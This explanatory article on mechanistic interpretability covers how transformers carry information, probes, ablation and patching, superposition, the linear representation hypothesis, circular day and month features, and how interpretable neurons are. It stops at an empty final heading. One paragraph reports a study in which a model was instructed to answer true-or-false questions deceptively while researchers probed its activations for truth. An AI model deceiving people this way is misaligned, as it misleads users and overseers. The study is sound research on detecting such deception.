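# How language models represent language at several scales at once, and the algorithms some of them learn

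## What is inside a language model and how researchers test it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current ones, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions improve. But nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to get from a sentence to a prediction, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

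Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those rules from the model's internals. This is difficult partly because a model holds information about a word, its sentence and the whole document in the same set of numbers. Another problem is determining whether the model ever applies a general procedure to those numbers or only uses many shortcuts.

### One sentence through a transformer

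Take the words "The dogs near the gate" and ask for the next one. "Are" would be grammatical, "is" would not.

A transformer receives no letters. A separate program cuts the text into tokens, units that are usually words or parts of words; suppose here that each word is one token. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and that number picks out a row in a large table. The row is a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the case of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to take apart. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that stands for the token's place in the text. (Many newer models bring position in elsewhere.)

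That leaves five vectors, one per word. Each is the start of a residual stream, the running vector at one token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Because each layer adds its result to the vector, whatever was there before stays in the sum. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this way of describing transformers, and most later work has adopted it.

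Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each. It then compares the query with every key:

weight on position j = softmax over j of (query · key_j / √d)

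Here d is the length of the query, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head mixes the values in those shares, passes the mixture through an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. *Talking Heads* (2024) sums this up by saying that queries and keys determine which tokens matter, while values and outputs determine what information moves. At "gate", for example, a head might put 0.8 of its weight on "dogs" and move little more than the fact that the subject is plural. The vector at "gate" would then hold information that the word "gate" cannot supply. No information moves from "gate" to "dogs", because "gate" comes later.

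The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, or MLP. It processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between words. In the standard design, each of its units, called neurons, measures how far the stream points along one direction and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function (the simplest one turns negative numbers into zero). The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the function's output and adds it to the stream.

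After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "gate" with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "are" scores 5 and "is" scores 3, then "are" is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as "is". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Because every part only adds, the stream at any position and depth is a plain sum:

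stream = token vector + position vector + everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written there

Transformers also rescale the vector before each part uses it. This slightly complicates the analysis, though most of the rescaling can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The sum lets a researcher calculate how much each component contributed to the score of "are".

### Weights and activations

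The matrices and stored vectors in that account are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The query at "gate", the 0.8 on "dogs" and the running vectors are activations, which the model computes again for each text. Changing "gate" to "gates" changes many activations but no weights.

The phrase "the model stores X" is imprecise because it can refer to either the weights or the activations. The fact that Paris is the capital of France must be in the weights, since the model can produce it in any conversation. The information that a particular sentence has a plural subject exists only in the activations, while the model processes that sentence.

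Weights and activations also give different kinds of evidence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compares weights to channels and activations to the traffic on them. Wang used the weights alone to score how well the directions each component writes line up with the directions each later component reads. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, and scoring them required no text. The resulting map shows which components could influence which others, but testing whether they do requires running the model and intervening on it. When Wang switched off one group of heads identified from the map, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to continue a sequence by copying from earlier in the text.

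### Scale, in two senses

Researchers use "scale" and "level" for two things that have little to do with each other.

Text scale is the length of text that a piece of information concerns. In the vector at "gate", the word's identity is word-scale information, its position at the end of the phrase "near the gate" is phrase-scale, the plural subject is sentence-scale, and the text being an English children's story is document-scale.

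Granularity is how general or specific a concept is. "Animal", "dog" and "terrier" differ in granularity, but all three can describe the same word, so moving between them doesn't change the text scale. A whole document can also be described generally, as a "legal text", or specifically, as a "residential lease". So if later layers were found to hold more information about whole sentences, that would not imply that they hold more abstract concepts.

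Both kinds of information end up superimposed, which here means simply that the model adds several pieces of information into one vector. A walker who goes three miles north and two miles east ends at a single point, and anyone with a map can still read off both distances. In the same way, if "plural subject" has one direction in the vector and "children's story" another, their sum preserves both. Interpretability researchers call such a property of the input a feature, and often picture it as a direction:

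activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation rather than a law, since some features have more complicated shapes. North and east are at right angles, but a model may represent more features than its vector has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

### A table, a bag of shortcuts and an algorithm

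For studying language models, a useful definition of an algorithm is a procedure with identifiable intermediate quantities that works across a class of inputs, including new ones. In *Position*, a paper that calls for more research on the algorithms inside language models, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) give the more usual definition, a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs. That definition is too broad here because it would include a list of memorized answers.

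A lookup table for adding two-digit numbers would hold an answer for each of the 8,100 ordered pairs. The row for 47 and 38, for example, would contain 85. If that row were missing, the table would give no answer for 47 + 38, even if it held the neighbouring rows.

The school method adds the units, 7 and 8, to get 15, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens, 4 and 3, and the carried 1 to get 8. It needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and repeating the same step handles numbers of any length. The method depends on the carry, an intermediate quantity that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

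A model can also reach 85 with a set of heuristics, which are rules that each give the right answer only on a limited pattern of inputs. One rule might place the sum of a number in the forties and a number in the thirties between 70 and 88. Another might give the sum a final digit of 5 when the final digits of the two numbers are 7 and 8, which leaves 75 and 85. A third rules out anything under 80 when both final digits are 5 or more. Each rule raises the score of every answer that fits it, and 85 gets the highest score. With enough of these rules, a model can do very well on ordinary sums but still fail on scattered inputs that few rules cover.

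Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that Llama3-8B, a Meta model trained on general text, does arithmetic largely in this last way, with a collection of shortcuts. One of its neurons, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The boundary between such a collection and an algorithm is not sharp, though. If the rule about final digits covered all hundred digit pairs, and the estimate of size were always close enough, the collection would add any two-digit numbers correctly, and whether to call it a bag of shortcuts or an algorithm would begin to seem a matter of wording.

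Correct answers alone cannot distinguish the three. Answers to questions the model has not seen can in principle, but it is hard to know which questions are unseen when a model was trained on much of the internet. A better test is to change an intermediate quantity, such as the carry in addition. A lookup table has no carry to change, but if a model computes 47 + 38 by carrying, then replacing its internal carry with the 0 from 41 + 38 should change its answer from 85 to 75.

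### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. For example, to test for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the vectors from one layer, labels each vector "singular subject" or "plural subject", and fits a weighted sum of the vector's entries that separates the two labels. High accuracy on new sentences means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes at each layer and position of Llama3-8B to pick the correct answer to a sum from 1,000 candidates. The probes did well only at the final position from layer 16 onward, which narrowed the search for the components that produce the answer.

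Ablation means switching off a component to see what changes in the output. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, but the rest of the model may never normally receive that value, so they often substitute the component's average output over many inputs. Ablating everything except a chosen set of components tests whether that set is sufficient. Nikankin and colleagues did this with a small set of heads plus the MLPs and kept 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. Ablating the set itself tests whether it is necessary. A component may still matter even if ablating it changes nothing, since another part of the model may supply the same information.

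Patching, a more specific test, replaces an activation with the one from another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama3-8B on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation at a time with the one it had produced on an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component matters to the calculation. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied a number or the operator to the final position. The middle and late MLPs had the large effects at that position. A set of components and connections like this one that together carry out one identifiable computation is called a circuit.

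Heads and MLPs each take part in many unrelated computations, and many researchers think single neurons do too. One way to separate what is mixed together is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many entries at once, but some information is always lost. People or other models then label each entry by looking at the texts on which it is active.

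An attribution graph is a diagram of how features led to one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's MLPs, replace the MLPs with it, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. They then prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behavior explained by about 20%. One prompt contains the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an open bracket and the letter N, and an 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths to "DAG", starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote that word's first letter in the right place.

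However, the graph describes the stand-in, and the largest stand-in for that model produced the same next token as the model on only about half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. They therefore change the features in the original model and check that the effects agree with the graph, which they mostly do. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

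### A property the model holds and does not use

Subject–verb agreement is a good test case. The verb should agree with its subject in number, regardless of the number of any other noun (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*).

Suppose the vector at the last word in a small model has a value along each of two perpendicular directions, A and B. The value along A is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The value along B follows the same rule for the nearer noun, "gate". Suppose also that the score of "are" minus the score of "is" equals 4 times the value along A and does not depend on the value along B.

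| Vector at the last word | A (subject) | B (nearer noun) | "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs near the gate" | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| The same, with B from "The dogs near the gates" | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| The same, with A from "The dog near the gate" | −1 | −1 | −4 |

A probe for the number of the nearer noun would be right every time, because it could read B. But patching B has no effect, while patching A flips the verb. The model represents both properties but uses only A, at least for this word. If the sentence went on to "are waiting for someone to open", B might well determine whether the next word is "it" or "them".

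The probe for the subject can also mislead researchers in a subtler way. If the two nouns in every training sentence were both singular or both plural, the probe could put half its weight on B and still score 100%.

Something like this happens in real models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged statements true or false while instructed to answer deceptively. They took a probe that reads truth from the activations and split its direction into features with a sparse autoencoder. Separately, they ranked the features by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 for both the probe and the model's answer. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random ones. The gap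 shrinks to 12.2% against 8.5% when they rank the features on half the statements and test on the other half, so the probe's own features are better described as "mostly unused" than "unused".

Probes can recover information that a network does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. In networks that started with random vectors, accuracy was only 60 to 63%.

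A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but patching those parts changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the same parts, but patching them had little effect.

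## How one vector holds more features than it has dimensions

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but each of its vectors has only 768 numbers. It cannot reserve one dimension for each possible current token, let alone for every property of the sentence and document that might affect the next one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents features as overlapping directions. This can work because only a few of the features are present in any one text.

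### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to show how this can work. Its input x is a list of feature strengths. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to recover the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the compressed vector with that feature's direction. If two directions are not perpendicular, part of one feature shows up in the reading for the other, which is called interference.

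Suppose there are three features and two dimensions, and b is zero. The features can be represented by three arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so each feature adds −1/2 times its strength to the reading for each of the other two.

| Strengths of the three features | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
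| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single feature exactly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are present at full strength, it reconstructs each at half strength. If one of the two is weak, its output can be zero. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, and the network produces the same output as it does for an empty input.

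Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, which costs a squared error of 1 whenever the third is present. The triangle costs 1/2 when two features are present and 3 when all three are. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average costs are:

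- dropping one feature: p
- the triangle: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The triangle's error is about 66 times smaller at p = 1%, equal at about 46%, and slightly larger at 50%. So superposition reduces error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when the network learned the directions in training. It had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so some of the interference is positive,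 and the network learned slightly negative offsets to push that interference below zero.

The ReLU is essential here because a purely linear network would leave the −1/2 in its output and would never benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

One reason for that suspicion is that real features are not independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on data recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the network learned overlapping directions for them, and the presence of "December" then helped it recover "Christmas". With only 200 dimensions, the words clustered by subject. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions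 but returned when training also penalized large weights, as language-model training usually does. Related features also cluster in real language models, which is hard to explain if interference is always harmful.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a simpler example of overlap that reflects the data rather than a shortage of dimensions. The features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane because of how the three relate to each other. The features for heads and tails lie along a separate axis.

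### How much room there is

High-dimensional spaces have far more room than a plane. A random direction in d dimensions has d entries, each typically about 1/√d in size. The dot product of two such directions adds up d products, each about 1/d in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Most of the sum cancels, and what remains is typically about √d × 1/d:

typical cosine between two random directions ≈ 1/√d

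For d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. The angle is about 89 degrees.

Much larger overlaps are extremely rare. In 4,096 dimensions, 50,000 random directions would probably include no pair with a cosine above 0.1, and a billion billion directions would probably include no pair above 0.2. For any fixed limit on the overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

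However, interference adds up. If 100 features are present at strength 1, each shifts the reading for any other feature by about 0.016. If the signs of these shifts are random, the total is typically about 0.16 in size. If all the signs agree, it is about 1.6, which is more than the feature itself would contribute if it were present at strength 1.

The number of features present at once is therefore the tighter limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a model needs if it has m features, at most k of them are present at once, and a linear readout has to recover every one to within a small error:

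d of the order of k² log m is enough

They also proved that a model cannot do much better. To keep the total interference below some tolerance when k features are present at once, each overlap must be below that tolerance divided by k, which is where the k² comes from. Increasing the number of features from a million to a trillion only doubles the required d, but doubling k quadruples it.

A non-linear decoder that searches for the sparsest list of features that fits the vector would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. But a neuron in the next layer takes just one weighted sum, and Garg and colleagues also showed that adding an offset and a function like the ReLU to this readout hardly helps.

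Their analysis distinguishes the direction a model writes for a feature from the direction it uses to read that feature, which discussions of superposition often treat as the same. "Cat" and "happy" could have similar writing directions without interfering, as long as each feature's reading direction is perpendicular to the other's writing direction.

This section is about vectors such as the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects such vectors to hold more features than they have dimensions, but does not expect the same of MLP neurons.

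### Superposition and scaling laws

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls roughly as a power of their size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition is an important part of the reason.

They took the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, gave it up to 10,240 features, and varied the width m of the compressed vector. Some features were far more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training term that either shrank the weights or pushed each feature's weight vector towards length 1.

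When the term shrank the weights, the network stored only the most common features, and nearly all its loss came from the features it left out. How quickly the loss fell as the network widened then depended on how often each feature appeared in the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. With other patterns of frequency, the loss did not follow a power law.

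When the term pushed the directions towards length 1, the network stored everything and the loss came from overlaps. A typical overlap is about 1/√m and the loss depends on its square, so

loss ∝ 1/m

The loss fell as 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, decayed exponentially or decreased linearly. It fell faster than 1/m only when a few features were so common that the rare ones got badly overlapping directions.

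Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of real models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix of stored vectors that the model uses to score the next token. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m. Next they fitted each model's loss with

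loss = C/m^a + a constant

where the constant covers whatever width cannot fix, such as the unpredictability of text. The toy predicts a = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind models, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

That is a good match for such a simple toy model, but it is not strong evidence about the cause. Random directions also have squared overlaps of 1/m, so the measured overlaps would look much the same if the model had arranged its tokens at random. Wider models are also usually deeper, and the toy model has no layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the layers, and suggest that this part falls at a similar rate. They also leave open why language models store so much in superposition when training does not specifically encourage it. A more direct test would be to train language models of the same width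 and depth with different amounts of superposition.

### The linear representation hypothesis

So far each feature has had one direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models generally work this way. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) states this hypothesis as two rules, taken from Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means that if a text is both feedback and informal, the model adds the direction for feedback to the direction for informal writing. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger or more certain feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction.

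A good deal of evidence supports something like this. Linear probes can read many properties from activations. Researchers can also often change a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations, a technique called steering.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derived a more demanding prediction. If activations are sums of a few features from one fixed set, then sparse autoencoders of different sizes should keep finding the same features, starting with the most common. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 dictionary entries on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which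 finds the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually 0%.

This makes it less likely that the features are artifacts of the method. But comparing dictionaries cannot show that a model uses the features they share.

### Days and months on a circle

Days of the week do not fit well on a line. Sunday is next to Monday, but on a line that runs from Monday to Sunday those two are the furthest apart. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, both trained on general text, arrange the days in order around a circle. If the days have numbers a from 0 to 6, the position of each is approximately

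(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

Both models do the same with the twelve months, and GPT-2 also does it with the years of the twentieth century.

A two-dimensional feature could be two separate one-dimensional features, like latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle meets this condition, since knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values. To search for such features, they grouped sparse-autoencoder entries with similar directions and scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for irreducibility. The group for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th.

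Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the equivalent questions about months, the models got 125 and 143 of 144 right, respectively. The researchers then moved the point on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the vector at that token with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

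GPT-2 has the circles too, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months. So a circle does not imply that a model can calculate with it. The circle may come from the text the model learned from. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months occur together depends only on the gap between them. The pattern of co-occurrence therefore stays the same if every month moves forward by one, and a circle has the same symmetry. They proved that such statistics produce circles in simple word-embedding models, and the predicted shapes also matched those in large language models. The shapes remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends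 the proof to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

The circles refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they are consistent with activations being sums of features. Each circle lies in a plane, and the model adds a point on the circle to the rest of the vector. Two linear probes, one for the cosine of the point's angle and one for the sine, can recover the day. Engels and colleagues therefore describe superposition in terms of many nearly perpendicular low-dimensional spaces instead of directions, though most of these spaces may still be lines. They found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

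### One steering vector, four tasks

Hewitt's experiments, from November 2026, challenge both of Olah's rules. In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains models, to find one steering vector and four strengths at which to add it. Each strength steered the model for a different task, and only that task. One task was to write responses with a negative tone. If a feature's intensity always corresponded to the scale of its vector, adding the vector at a greater strength would produce more of the same behavior.

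In the second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered well for a different task. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. If the vectors composed by addition, the sum should have steered for a mixture of the first two tasks.

It is not hard to see how a network could respond this way. Suppose a is the strength along some direction, and three neurons that read this direction together compute

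ReLU(a − 1) − 2 × ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

The result is zero up to a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is zero again from a = 3 onwards. These neurons respond only to a medium dose, and others could respond to higher or lower ones. Transformers also rescale their vectors, which further complicates the response. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, presented at ICML 2026, distinguishes steering's effect on the vector's length from its effect on the vector's angle to the concept's direction. A larger dose can change the balance between these effects.

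The three-neuron example works even if the activations on ordinary text are perfect sums of features. So Hewitt's results refute the assumption that a model must respond to a direction in proportion to its strength. They refute the hypothesis about how models represent features only if the steering vectors are features. An optimizer searched for vectors with this odd behavior, and ordinary text may never produce anything like them.

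Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it. In Hewitt's view, vectors found by gradient descent are no less natural than those from sparse autoencoders or from differences between average activations, and they steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

This is a fair reply to researchers who treat any vector that steers well as a feature. But steering well is not evidence that the model ever uses the vector. Researchers could check this by running a large amount of ordinary text through the model to see whether its activations ever reach the four strengths along Hewitt's direction, and whether they do so in texts related to the four tasks.

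Hewitt argues against the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features behave linearly, and especially against relying on it in safety work. This leaves open that some directions do behave linearly. Steering clearly suits some behaviors better than others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the examples used to build the vector all shift the activations in similar directions, and is unreliable when the behavior has no coherent direction. Even a vector that works well at one strength needs separate tests at other strengths and in combination with other vectors.

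## What the weights store: neurons and parameter components

A direction in the residual stream affects the output only through the weights that act on it. Most of a typical language model's weights are in its MLPs, so neurons are the obvious place to look for what the model learned in training.

### How a neuron reads and writes

In the standard design, a neuron's incoming weights determine which pattern it detects in the stream, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream when that pattern is present. Suppose a neuron's incoming vector points in the "plural subject" direction, and its outgoing vector raises the score of "are" by 0.5 and lowers that of "is" by 0.5 for each unit of activation. In "The dogs near the gate", an activation of 3 would raise the score of "are" relative to "is" by 3.

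Most current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron reads the stream twice:

activation = SiLU(gate vector · x) × (input vector · x)

added to the stream = activation × output vector

Here x is the rescaled stream, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. Unlike the output of a ReLU, the activation can be strongly negative:

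| Gate vector · x | Input vector · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | +2 | +7.9 |
| +4 | −2 | −7.9 |
| −4 | +2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | +0.14 |

When the gate is open, the sign of the second reading determines whether the model adds or subtracts the output vector. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for browsing such neurons, therefore separates the four combinations of signs, which sometimes have quite different functions. Other researchers treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" and describe each separately.

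Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both where the next words should be John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the model adds the reverse of the neuron's output vector. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

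*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classified the neurons of 12 language models by comparing the vectors each neuron reads with the vector it writes. In many neurons, the two reading vectors (gate and input) were nearly perpendicular but seemed to represent the same concept, so one may serve as a check on the other. Neurons that strengthen a direction they read were most common in the early-middle layers, while later layers tended towards neurons that weaken it.

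### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Early work on image models suggested that interpreting a network takes more than listing what each neuron does, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more features than it has neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several features.

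Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. Anthropic (2023) concluded from a small one-layer model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which replace the neurons with a learned dictionary.

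Four studies published in 2026 give reasons to doubt the still common view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from this view.

### The evidence for neurons

The earliest of the four concerns subject–verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is right and "has" is wrong. They estimated each neuron's effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the neurons with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured how much of the gap survived:

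faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with every neuron ablated) / (gap in the full model − gap with every neuron ablated)

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons brought this ratio close to 1. Ablating only those 200 brought it close to 0. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse partly because they used the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output vector, which sum the contributions of all the layer's neurons, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but not on each entry of the output vector. The rest of the improvement came from a better method of estimating effects.

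Even in a small circuit, a neuron may have more than one meaning. A neuron that matters for grammatical agreement might do something unrelated when the model processes a recipe.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model trained on general text. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons. In the audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

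Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends during training to cases close to the ones it already covers. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these responses would call the neuron polysemantic.

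Some of the support comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. They did not mix unrelated features the most, as they should have if networks pack such features together when they run short of neurons.

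That is a good test for an image model. The 90% figure for language models is much less reliable, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If all of these count as related, a rater who looks hard enough could find a connection between many contexts. A useful control would be to mix the contexts of two different neurons and see how often the same procedure still finds one main job.

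The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) relied less on judgment. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs and sends each token through only a few. For each input, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these expert layers, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

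So the neurons have most of their effect when they are strongly active. However, loss falls slowly as models grow, so a difference of a few percent in loss can separate models of noticeably different sizes. Weak activations may also matter more for some abilities than they do on average. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the nonlinear function in a small set of neurons sharply damaged a model's grammar. Doing the same to many more neurons outside that set left grammar largely intact. As the table above shows, a function like SiLU produces a small nonzero output even when its input is negative, and a description based on a neuron's strongest activations would miss that output.

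Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they took part in, based on which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later ones used it. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second group for "Tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

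Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and other tests measured how much the description could predict. Given only the description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since "mentions Colorado" would pass it even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts. Predicting the activation token by token is harder. Replacing strong activations with predicted ones repaired 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult to do with a wrong description.

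### What activates a neuron and what it adds

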